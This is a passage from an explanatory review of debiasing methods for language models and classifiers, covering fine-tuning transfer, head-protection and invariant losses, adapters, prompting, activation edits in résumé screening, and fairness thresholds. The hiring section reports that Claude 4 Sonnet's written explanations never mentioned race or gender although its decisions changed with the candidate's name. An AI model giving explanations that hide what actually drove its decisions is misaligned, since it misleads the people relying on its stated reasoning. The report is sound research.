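According to the linear argument, fine-tuning should overwrite what the new data bear on and leave the rest alone, whether that is a bias or a repair. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits most of the evidence. Biographies are full of clues to gender even without names and pronouns, so a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of them can form new associations regardless of the ones it had before. Comments that mention any particular minority are much rarer, so the earlier associations with "gay" or "Muslim" are more likely to survive. This would explain why Steed and colleagues saw more transfer in toxicity than in occupations, and why Jin and colleagues had more success with group names than with gender.

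The studies also used different debiasing methods. Jin and colleagues used labelled examples to teach a model not to rely on group names when detecting hate speech, then used it to detect hate speech again. Sent-Debias subtracts a direction, and the methods that Kaneko and colleagues tested adjust a model on general news text, so neither approach teaches the model anything about the eventual task. When Jin and colleagues made the second task different from the first, moving from occupations to pronouns, their approach also failed to beat plain fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues thought their results tended to support those of Jin and colleagues, since both suggest that a round of fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learnt in pre-training.

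Much of the remaining conflict comes from the choice of baseline. The WinoBias gap of 9.3 is better than the 10.5 after ordinary transfer but worse than the 8.0 after plain fine-tuning. The first comparison matters to a developer who has to start from an already fine-tuned model, and the second to one who can start from the original RoBERTa.

For gender, the evidence gives little reason to expect that debiasing a pre-trained model will make a fine-tuned classifier fairer. The main limitation of this evidence is its age. The language-model experiments on transfer used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which have at most a few hundred million parameters and were usually fine-tuned by retraining every layer. Today's models are far larger, and people often adapt them by changing a small fraction of the parameters or none at all, which preserves more of the original model, including its biases and any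 repairs.

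## Can debiasing be made to last through later training or prompting?

Fine-tuning can undo debiasing. In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) argue that it rarely reduces bias any further. They say that if the task data are biased, the debiased model's bias is an approximate lower bound on the bias of the fine-tuned model.

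### How firm is the lower bound?

Liu and colleagues debiased BERT with gender-swapped text, then fine-tuned it on three datasets, two about whether one sentence implies another and one about toxic comments. They varied the share of training sentences containing female words from none to all, and the number of examples from 100 to 10,000. After fine-tuning, the debiased model's StereoSet score peaked at around 55 (50 is ideal). With the smallest samples, the score stayed close to what it was before fine-tuning.

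A model fine-tuned on 100 examples has barely changed, so the small-sample result is unsurprising. The share of sentences with female words is also a poor measure of a dataset's bias, because a sentence about a female surgeon counts the same as one about a female nurse. Liu and colleagues call the bound empirical rather than theoretical and tested it only on BERT-sized models.

Their remedy, ProSocialTuning, protects individual attention heads, the parts of the model that determine which other words each word's vector draws on. To measure a head's contribution to bias, they replace "nurse" with "man" in a prompt such as "The nurse is great" and calculate how much the change, passing through that head, alters the odds of "he" against "she":

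$$e=\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{man})\,/\,P(\text{she}\mid\text{man})}{P(\text{he}\mid\text{nurse})\,/\,P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse})}-1$$

If the odds of "he" rise from 0.5 to 0.6, the head's effect is 0.2. Debiasing reduced this effect in some heads but not in others, and fine-tuning then rearranged the effects again. ProSocialTuning therefore adds a penalty to the task loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{h\in S}\frac{a_h}{\sum_{j\in S}a_j}\,\big\|\theta_h-\theta_h^{\text{debiased}}\big\|^2$$

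*K* is the number of heads, *S* contains the heads that debiasing improved, and $\theta_h$ holds the weights of head *h*. The penalty pulls those weights back towards their debiased values, most strongly for heads with a high $a_h$, which measures importance to the task. To estimate $a_h$, the program adds random noise to the weights and learns how much noise each one tolerates.

These are the results for BERT, with the task score first and the bias score second:

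| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Debiased, then fine-tuned | ProSocialTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.795 / 0.021 | 0.751 / 0.020 | 0.747 / 0.012 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.507 / 0.197 | 0.473 / 0.184 | 0.460 / 0.169 |
| Occupations | 0.722 / 0.018 | 0.668 / 0.013 | 0.661 / 0.003 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from the initial debiasing, which ran for 150 passes through the text. With 25 passes, ProSocialTuning reached an accuracy of 0.697 on occupations, but the bias score was 0.011 instead of 0.003.

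The lower bound doesn't explain the best result. On occupations, bias in the task itself fell by three quarters with ProSocialTuning, but the StereoSet score fell only from 54.78 to 54.67, still well above the debiased model's 53.20. Holding the heads in place may help for some reason that StereoSet doesn't measure.

### Debiasing while the model learns its task

Another option is to debias during fine-tuning, so that no later round of training can undo it. *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that some features of a sentence determine its label and others merely accompany it. In a film review, "good" and "bad" determine whether it is positive, while "he" and "she" should make no difference.

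The method first collects the task sentences that contain gendered or stereotypical words. It adds a gender-swapped copy of each with the same label, so "proves once again he hasn't lost his touch" gains a counterpart with "she" and "her". It then searches Wikipedia, Reddit and other sources for similar sentences to add variety. During fine-tuning, the model minimises the ordinary task loss plus a multiple of

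$$L_{\text{invariant}}=\text{mean}_n(R_n)+\text{variance}_n(R_n)$$

where $R_n$ is the error on the sentences for gender *n*. Suppose the error is 0.2 on the male versions and 0.6 on the female ones. The mean is 0.4 and the variance 0.04. A model with an error of 0.4 on both has the same mean but no variance, so the loss favours it.

The table gives average SEAT effect sizes for BERT, where 0 is ideal. Auto-Debias is an earlier method that uses automatically generated prompts to find and reduce bias before fine-tuning.

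| Method | Before fine-tuning | Film reviews | Grammar | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Auto-Debias | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Causal-Debias | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Auto-Debias had the best bias score before fine-tuning but lost much of its advantage afterwards. After fine-tuning on film reviews and grammar, its bias score was worse than that of BERT without debiasing. Causal-Debias had the best bias score after fine-tuning on each of the three tasks, and it performed the tasks slightly better than ordinary BERT. With RoBERTa, however, Causal-Debias lowered performance on the grammar task from 57.6 to 54.1.

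In the Sent-Debias row, bias fell during fine-tuning on film reviews and on grammar, and both results are exceptions to the lower bound. They don't refute Liu and colleagues, because SEAT and StereoSet measure different things, but they suggest that the bound depends on which test is used.

Zhou and colleagues measured bias only with SEAT and CrowS-Pairs. They didn't check whether the finished classifier gives the same rating to a review of an actress and an otherwise identical review of an actor, which is what the invariant loss trains it to do. The approach also requires deciding where gender is relevant for each task. For example, they note that pronouns determine the right answer when the task is to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Deciding this for each task is a more sensible way to keep useful gender information than using a single word list for all purposes, though the work must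 be repeated for each system.

### Small add-ons instead of new weights

Parameter-efficient methods leave the original model frozen and train a small number of extra parameters. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained three kinds of add-on with gender-swapped Wikipedia text. An adapter is a small network inside each layer. In their BERT experiment, it compressed 768 numbers into 16 and then expanded them again. Prefix tuning gives the attention heads in every layer 16 extra vectors, while prompt tuning adds 16 vectors to the input only. The adapters had 304,320 parameters, under 0.3% of the model.

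| Method | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 29.7 |
| Retraining all weights | 56.1 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 81.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.6 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 31.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 57.6 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 30.6 |
| Adapters | 51.7 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 |

Adapters reduced the bias scores most. They also damaged GPT-2 far less than retraining every weight, which nearly tripled its perplexity. The StereoSet scores still show a clear preference for stereotypes, and the add-ons worked less well for race and religion than for gender.

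A separate add-on could in principle survive later training, because a developer can freeze it and train other parameters for the task. Xie and Lukasiewicz didn't test this. In their WinoBias experiment, they fine-tuned the original models, not the debiased ones.

An add-on also has the advantage that a system can switch it off. *Acmite* (2026) compares each input *x* with a stored list of stereotype-related concepts $B_i$ and activates its debiasing adapter only if the closest match is close enough:

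$$\max_i\,\cos\big(e(x),e(B_i)\big)\ge\tau$$

Here *e* turns text into an embedding and τ is a threshold. The rule leaves unrelated inputs unchanged, but it detects only the topic of a sentence. It doesn't distinguish facts from prejudices, because a sentence that correctly calls a particular nurse a woman is also close to a stereotype about nurses.

### Cleaning the text before pre-training

If a model never learns a stereotype in pre-training, fine-tuning can't uncover it. Testing this on BERT takes more than 500 GPU-hours for each pre-training run. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a much smaller BERT-like model as a stand-in, which trains on about 100 million words in roughly 30 GPU-hours.

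The first step was to add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the training text 59% longer. Bias stopped growing as training went on, and language performance nearly caught up with the baseline. Duplicating the same number of random sentences slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only a little, so the balance of genders mattered, not just the repetition.

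They also deleted all the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the text. This reduced bias significantly, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little, perhaps because the model introduced its own biases. A program that randomly changed the gender and race of people mentioned in the text worked best. It lowered bias more than swapping alone and slightly improved performance.

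Trhlik and colleagues justify the stand-in with a correlation of 0.98 between its responses to existing debiasing methods and BERT's. That figure is based on about eight interventions, and they chose the weighting of bias and performance that makes the correlation as high as possible. The bias score combines CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The experiments stop before any fine-tuning, so they don't show that the benefit lasts. Steed and colleagues found nearly the same occupation gaps in a model with no pre-training, which is a reason to doubt that cleaner pre-training text would be enough for a task whose own data are biased.

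### Bias in prompted models

Many developers prompt a large model with instructions, and sometimes a few worked examples, without ever fine-tuning it, so its weights don't change. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Bias after Prompting*, using Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

They turned the WinoBias sentences into multiple-choice questions about whom a pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they took the rate at which the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male and subtracted the rate when the pronoun was female. They calculated this difference once from the model's plain continuations of the text and again from its answers to prompts. The table shows the average size of the difference, in percentage points.

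| Model | Plain continuation | Prompt without examples | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

Across occupations, the differences before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. On questions about other groups, the correlations ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

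Prompting more than halved the average difference in Llama 3 70B, but the correlation was still 0.94, so the pattern persisted even where the bias shrank. Both measurements use the same sentences and weights, so strong agreement is expected. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes.

Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, is more informative because this training changes the weights. The patterns of bias before and after tuning correlated at 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon. The average difference fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and hardly changed in Falcon. General instruction tuning doesn't seem to change these associations much, unlike fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of biographies.

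### Can a prompt remove the bias?

Sivakumar and colleagues tried several debiasing prompts. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, and accuracy is measured on sentences that grammar alone can resolve.

| Prompt | Average difference | Correlation with original bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Instruction against bias | 25.8 | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Model explains stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 | 94.0% |
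| Neutral placeholders first, then the real words | 5.7 | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| "All" members of each job have the unexpected gender | 18.1 | −0.62 | 87.9% |
| "Most" members of each job have the unexpected gender | 9.3 | −0.47 | 96.0% |

Simply asking for fairness did little. Placeholders worked well in this model, but in the other three the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. The last two prompts contain statements such as "most drummers are women", which push the model towards the opposite stereotype. A negative correlation means the bias has been reversed rather than removed, and whoever writes these prompts has to know which stereotype to reverse. In Falcon, the correlation was still 0.87 even with the "all" version.

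Adding up to 100 worked examples didn't remove the pattern either. The most effective set used anti-stereotypical examples and focused on the jobs with the worst bias. It reduced Llama 3 8B's average difference to 15.1 points, but the correlation never fell below 0.90.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, are more favourable to prompts. They compared debiasing by fine-tuning and by prompting in eight small models of 61 to 256 million parameters. At matched levels of bias reduction, prompting reduced performance less on reading, inference and pronoun tasks. Prompting also changed the models' internal state less. The cosine between the original and debiased output vectors was 0.73 to 0.87 with prompting and 0.51 to 0.66 with fine-tuning.

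Intrinsic scores predicted behaviour on tasks somewhat better with prompting (correlations of 0.29 to 0.44) than with fine-tuning (−0.02 to 0.25). With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so none of these is. They are also much lower than Sivakumar and colleagues' figures because Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the models with the worst intrinsic scores also behave worst, while Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether a single model keeps its own pattern across jobs.

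Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, conclude that meaningful debiasing requires training. They gave Mistral 1,000 descriptions of people, each in a male and a female version, and asked which of 26 emotions the person felt. Before debiasing, the number of times Mistral chose an emotion differed significantly between men and women only for pleasure. After fine-tuning on both versions of 100 other descriptions, there were no significant differences. A prompt with two worked examples produced significant differences for five emotions.

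With 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one significant result would occur by chance, so the original model had little detectable bias for training to remove. The five differences after the worked examples are better evidence, but only of harm from one prompt. The test also compares totals, so it would miss a model that adds "fear" to some women's descriptions and removes it from others.

### Editing gender and race directions in hiring decisions

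In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared prompting with directly editing a model's internal vectors. They gave models real résumés, changing only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate for an IT job. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

In a simple version of the task, the warnings kept the difference in interview rates between groups below 2 percentage points. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the description of company culture on Meta's careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. In Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The gender gaps followed the same pattern but were generally smaller.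 The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, behaved similarly.

The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but its explanations of those decisions never mentioned race or gender.

The edit uses a separate set of artificial prompts about men and women. In each layer, it averages the model's internal vectors for each gender, subtracts one average from the other and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The result, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction *u*. The edit then moves every vector *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

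$$b=\tfrac12\big(\mu_{\text{f}}\cdot u+\mu_{\text{m}}\cdot u\big),\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

The same formula removes a race direction, and the program applies both edits to every word in every layer whenever the model runs. The edits work like the subtraction in hard debiasing, but they move the component to the midpoint between the two groups' averages instead of to zero. If the averages for women and men are 3 and 5, the edit moves everyone to 4, while ordinary subtraction would move them to 0, which is below both averages. In preliminary tests, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers when the component was set to zero.

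After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. Directions learnt from names also reduced racial bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Deleting names would not have reduced the bias in that case.

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Candidates accepted in realistic prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
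| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The drop in MMLU score was small except in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the last row. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group would raise the overall rate by 6 points, or by about 12 if done for both race and gender. The rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

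### What an edit at every use can't reach

A run-time edit avoids relearning because no training follows it. The weights keep their associations, but the edit sets the gender component to the same value for everyone each time the model makes a decision. Applying the edit in every layer also stops later layers from rebuilding that component from other information. A developer who fine-tuned the model afterwards would have to re-estimate the directions the edit uses. Fine-tuning with the edit switched on could teach the model to infer gender from information that a linear edit doesn't remove.

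A model's behaviour can change while the gender information remains. Simai and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B from one gender to the other just before it chose its next word. Adding a fixed vector, the usual method, made the model prefer words of the new gender 92.6% of the time, but a new probe could still identify the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% without steering. The added vector probably revealed the original gender, since its direction depended on that gender. Their own method switched the preference in 99.2% of cases and cut the probe's accuracy to 63.3%, but recognition of professions fell by 6.7 points.

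Edits that target a direction may not equalise outcomes between groups. *DSO* (2025) found that existing steering methods struggle to do this, and instead uses reinforcement learning to find edits that equalise outcomes directly. Even when outcomes are equal, a model may still treat groups differently internally. In a hiring test, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that an internal signal of expertise, which influences hiring decisions, differed between demographic groups even where the decisions did not directly show a difference.

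The edit requires access to a model's internal vectors, so customers of a closed commercial model can't apply it themselves. It also doesn't distinguish legitimate gender information from bias. That matters little when a model screens IT résumés, but a translation model with the same edit could lose information about whether "the doctor" is a woman. Karvonen and Marks measured general ability with MMLU, and such a loss would barely affect MMLU scores.

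The test also compares identical résumés under different names, but real men and women often describe their work differently and have different career histories. A model that marks down career breaks would treat "John" and "Mary" alike when both have one, but would still reject more women if women take more breaks.

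## Can predictions be adjusted instead of embeddings?

Recruiters act on lists of candidates, so a developer can correct the list and leave the model's embeddings and weights unchanged. This is called post-processing. It can give men and women equal true positive rates even when the embeddings contain many stereotypes. But someone has to decide what to equalise, and the correction usually depends on knowing or guessing each person's gender.

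### The argument against blinding a model

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan were sceptical of debiasing from the start, in a 2016 draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the paper that introduced WEAT. *Science* published the paper in 2017. By "bias" they meant any regularity a model learns from how people use words, including harmless ones such as the link between flowers and pleasantness. They argued that bias in this sense is part of meaning, so deleting it deletes knowledge about the world.

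They also doubted that anyone could specify what to delete, because ideas about prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. For example, embeddings link mental illness with more negative words than physical illness, and it isn't obvious who should decide whether to correct that. What to delete also depends on the task. A link between "nurse" and women is a defect in a tool that rates job applicants, but a historian needs it to infer from old job adverts who did which work.

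Caliskan and colleagues described debiasing as "fairness through blindness" because it changes how a system perceives the world instead of how it acts. They warned that prejudice can return through other clues, and words do still cluster by gender after hard debiasing. Their claim that debiasing damages meaning has weaker support, because hard debiasing removed the gender component from nearly a whole vocabulary and barely changed the scores on word-similarity tests.

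They suggested instead that a system could keep its information about stereotypes but follow explicit rules against acting on it, as people can. They cited a laboratory study in which scores on the Implicit Association Test didn't predict how cooperatively people behaved. They admitted that their idea would be hard to turn into an algorithm, so they argued for correcting decisions but gave no method for doing it.

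Bryson (2016) raised a political objection in a blog post about the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues. If machines use a corrected language, their users may gradually adopt it, and technology companies would then be choosing the new norms.

### The case for cleaning a shared embedding once

Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the view that people should debias society rather than word embeddings. They replied that software should at least not amplify society's biases, and that debiased embeddings might help reduce them a little.

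Debiasing one shared model would also spare other developers the work of correcting each system separately. Jin and colleagues point out that this work can include choosing a fairness measure for every new task and collecting demographic information about users.

For gender, though, the fine-tuning experiments give little evidence that debiasing the embeddings reduces bias in the finished system. The case for debiasing embeddings is stronger when the model isn't trained further, as in a search engine that ranks pages directly by the distances between embeddings.

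### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria for fair decisions and a way to meet them without retraining. Let *A* be a person's gender, *Y* the truth (1 for a surgeon, 0 for anyone else) and $\hat Y$ the prediction. Equalised odds means that the prediction is independent of gender once the truth is fixed:

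$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,\,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,\,Y=y)\qquad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

For *y* = 1, this requires equal true positive rates, so the classifier recognises the same share of male and female surgeons. For *y* = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, so among people in other jobs, the classifier labels the same share of men and women as surgeons. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for *y* = 1, which means a true positive rate gap of zero.

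Hardt and colleagues rejected two simpler ideas. Withholding gender from the classifier fails because other features reveal it. Demographic parity, which requires selecting the same share of each group, lets an employer pick qualified men and unqualified women as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups really differ, as men and women do in how many are surgeons, whereas equalised odds always allows one.

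Most classifiers compute a score *R* and say yes when it exceeds a threshold. Post-processing keeps the score and gives each group its own threshold $t_A$:

$$\tilde Y=1\quad\text{if}\quad R>t_A$$

### Moving one threshold

In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 biographies of men, including 400 surgeons, and 1,000 biographies of women, including 100 surgeons. It labels everyone who scores above 0.5 a surgeon, which correctly identifies 75% of the male surgeons and 60% of the female surgeons. The developer then lowers the threshold for women to 0.4.

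| | Men, 0.5 | Women, 0.5 | Women, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons recognised | 300 of 400 (75%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Others labelled surgeons | 60 of 600 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Share of "surgeon" labels that are correct | 83% | 57% | 51% |

With the change, the classifier recognises 15 more female surgeons but mislabels 27 more women in other jobs as surgeons. Its total mistakes rise from 245 to 257, and its accuracy falls from 87.8% to 87.2%. Women's share of the surgeons it recognises rises from 17% to 20%, which matches their share of all the surgeons.

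Raising the men's threshold until the classifier recognised only 60% of male surgeons would also achieve equal opportunity, but it would miss 60 more men and help no women. The criterion doesn't favour either solution, so the developer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

Equalised odds isn't satisfied yet, because the false positive rate is 10% for men and 8% for women. Setting a separate threshold for each group often can't equalise both the true and false positive rates, so Hardt and colleagues add randomness. They may use two thresholds for a group and label people who score between them at random, with a fixed probability. In the example, one solution is to ignore the scores of 3% of the women, chosen at random, and label three quarters of those women surgeons. Both rates then match the men's, but only because the classifier mislabels about 18 more women without finding any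 more surgeons, so it is unclear whom this helps.

Because the classifier chooses among 28 occupations, every biography that moves to "surgeon" leaves another category. Some of the 27 new mistakes may be biographies of female physicians that the classifier had labelled correctly, so closing the gap for surgeons could create one for physicians.

The developer also needs a sample with known occupations and genders to choose the thresholds, because the true answers are usually unavailable when the system makes its predictions (*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, 2025). With 100 female surgeons in the sample, the measured rate of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so equal rates in the sample won't mean exactly equal rates later.

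### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Correcting a finished score loses little compared with building fairness into training, provided the score is good. If *R\** is the best possible score and *Y\** the best fair decision rule, Hardt and colleagues prove that some rule derived from the actual score *R* satisfies

$$E[\ell(\tilde Y,Y)]\le E[\ell(Y^*,Y)]+2\sqrt2\;d_K(R,R^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss from a mistake, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance $d_K$ is the largest difference between the two scores in the share of people above a threshold, taken over all thresholds, both groups and both true outcomes. If $d_K$ is at most 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.028. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents a later method that matched the results of training-time methods almost exactly. But no threshold can separate female surgeons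 from female physicians well if the score barely distinguishes them, and Hardt and colleagues recommend looking for better data first.

They measured the cost on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score repay.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
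| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one threshold for everyone, Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced profit by about 7%. Equalised odds reduced profit far more because it forces the lender to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear this cost, because the lender can build a better score and rejected borrowers can't.

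Meeting either criterion doesn't prove that a system is fair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics for group, outcome and score. In one, the score relies on a stand-in for race, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it relies on income, which directly affects repayment. No test that uses only those three quantities can tell the cases apart, although most people would judge them differently.

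The criteria also treat the recorded outcome as correct. If "qualified" means "hired in the past" and the employer used to reject capable women, those women count as unqualified, and equalizing true positive rates does not help them.

### Holding predictions to the training data's ratio

Sometimes gender is part of the prediction, as when a program describes who is doing what in a photograph. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied two such systems in *Men Also Like Shopping*. One names the activity in a picture and the people and things involved, and the other lists the objects and the person's gender.

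In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men, but the trained system labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of new cooking pictures. Bias amplification is when predictions are more skewed than the training data, as they were here. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%, and for "tuning" it rose from 88% to 100%. When a system is unsure, it can gain accuracy by always guessing the more common gender, which exaggerates the imbalance. The surgeon classifier in *Bias in Bios* did something similar, since women made up a smaller share of the surgeons it recognised than of the profession.

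Zhao and colleagues corrected the predictions with a corpus-level constraint, a limit on the totals for a whole set of pictures. If *M* and *W* are the numbers of men and women that the system reports as cooking, and *b\** is the share of men in the training data, they require

$$b^*-\gamma\;\le\;\frac{M}{M+W}\;\le\;b^*+\gamma$$

with a margin γ of 0.05. For cooking, the share of men must therefore be between 28% and 38%. The lower limit is the same as $0.28W-0.72M\le0$.

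Finding the best labels for thousands of pictures jointly is very slow. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit with a price λ for breaking it:

1. Start with λ at 0 and label every picture separately, as usual.
2. Add up how far the labels break the limit, and raise λ in proportion: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(0.28W-0.72M)\big)$.
3. Label every picture again, with 0.28λ subtracted from the score for "woman cooking" and 0.72λ added to the score for "man cooking". Return to step 2 until the labels meet the limit or the program has made 100 passes.

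Suppose the system reports 84 women and 16 men in 100 cooking pictures. The excess is 0.28 × 84 − 0.72 × 16 = 12, and with η at 0.1, as in the experiments, λ becomes 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. The score for "man" then rises by 1.2 relative to "woman" in every cooking picture. Because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, the label can switch from "woman" to "man" wherever the system had rated a woman up to 3.3 times as likely as a man. Clear pictures keep their labels, which helps explain why accuracy barely drops.

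These are the results on the test pictures:

| | Activities, before → after | Objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average amplification | 0.042 → 0.025 | 0.040 → 0.021 |
| Activities or objects outside the margin | 149 → 102 | 38 → 16 |
| Performance | 24.14% → 24.01% | 45.40% → 45.38% |

Amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But 102 of the 212 activities still broke the limit, and the share of men among cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. The method adds the same amount to every cooking picture, whatever it shows. It worked least well for activities that were only slightly unbalanced in the training data.

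The method aims to match the training data's gender ratio, not to equalize it, so even if it succeeded completely, it would still predict about two women for every man in the kitchen. That target is sensible for describing photographs, because if two thirds of the cooks really are women, a system could report equal numbers only by getting some of them wrong. The same target would be a poor choice for a hiring tool trained on an employer's past choices.

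The constraint also applies only to totals, so a system could report the right number of men but identify the wrong people as men. Enforcing it requires a large batch of pictures at once, whereas most applications handle one request at a time.

The experiments used images and an older type of model, but amplification remains a concern for language models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines it in models trained on synthetic text, using true positive rate gaps on *Bias in Bios* instead of gender ratios.

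### Adjusting the output of large language models

Customers of a closed commercial model can't edit its vectors, but they can often see the probabilities it gives to different answers. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) builds fair classifiers from these probabilities. For a biography, one prompt asks for the person's occupation and another for their gender. A small program learns from labelled examples how to combine the two sets of probabilities into a fair decision, without changing the language model.

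They tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on *Bias in Bios* and four other datasets, and generally got better combinations of accuracy and fairness than with no correction. For the open models, they also trained fair classifiers on the embeddings. These did worse than the new method, probably because there was little training data. On a dataset about income, the new method used 4 numbers per person, while an embedding from the smaller Llama has 4,096, more than the 2,000 training examples. With much more data, the classifiers trained on embeddings did better than the new method.

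This comparison is with classifiers trained on embeddings, not with debiased embeddings. Xian and colleagues consider it unclear whether reducing the measured biases in language models makes classifiers fairer, because group fairness also depends on the task's data.

On the two income datasets, leaving out the prompt about a person's sex or race generally made the results worse, which is consistent with the argument for awareness over blindness. On *Bias in Bios*, leaving out the prompt about gender did no harm. The model's 28 occupation probabilities alone were enough to predict a person's gender with 87.7% accuracy, so the extra prompt added little, and withholding gender would not have hidden it.

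Other results on *Bias in Bios* are less reassuring. *Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an equalised-odds correction balanced accuracy and fairness better than two changes to training. It reached 93.3% accuracy on occupations, but the equalised-odds difference, which the correction is designed to bring to 0, was still 0.43.

Developers can also leave every model unmodified and choose the fairest. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 16 small language models by accuracy and by how much their predicted occupations differ between men and women, which is a form of demographic parity. Under some weightings of fairness against accuracy, the best choice is a model that labels only 28.7% of biographies correctly. Men and women in the data hold different jobs, so even a perfect classifier's predictions would differ by gender,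 and a bad classifier's predictions can differ less.

### Knowing someone's gender, and being allowed to use it

Separate thresholds for men and women require knowing each person's gender. Many systems don't collect it, and some people are neither men nor women. A program can infer gender from pronouns, as Xian and colleagues' method in effect does, but a woman misclassified as a man then gets the men's threshold. Editing a model's internal gender direction at run time doesn't require this information, because the edit is the same for everyone.

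Using different thresholds for men and women may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores for men and women on employment-related tests, such as 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. It is less clear how the rule applies to software that sorts résumés, because Congress had conventional tests in mind. Inferring gender instead of asking for it doesn't obviously help, because the decision still depends on gender. A method that applies the same decision rule to everyone is easier to defend, even if its developers used gender labels to build it.

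### When fairness criteria conflict

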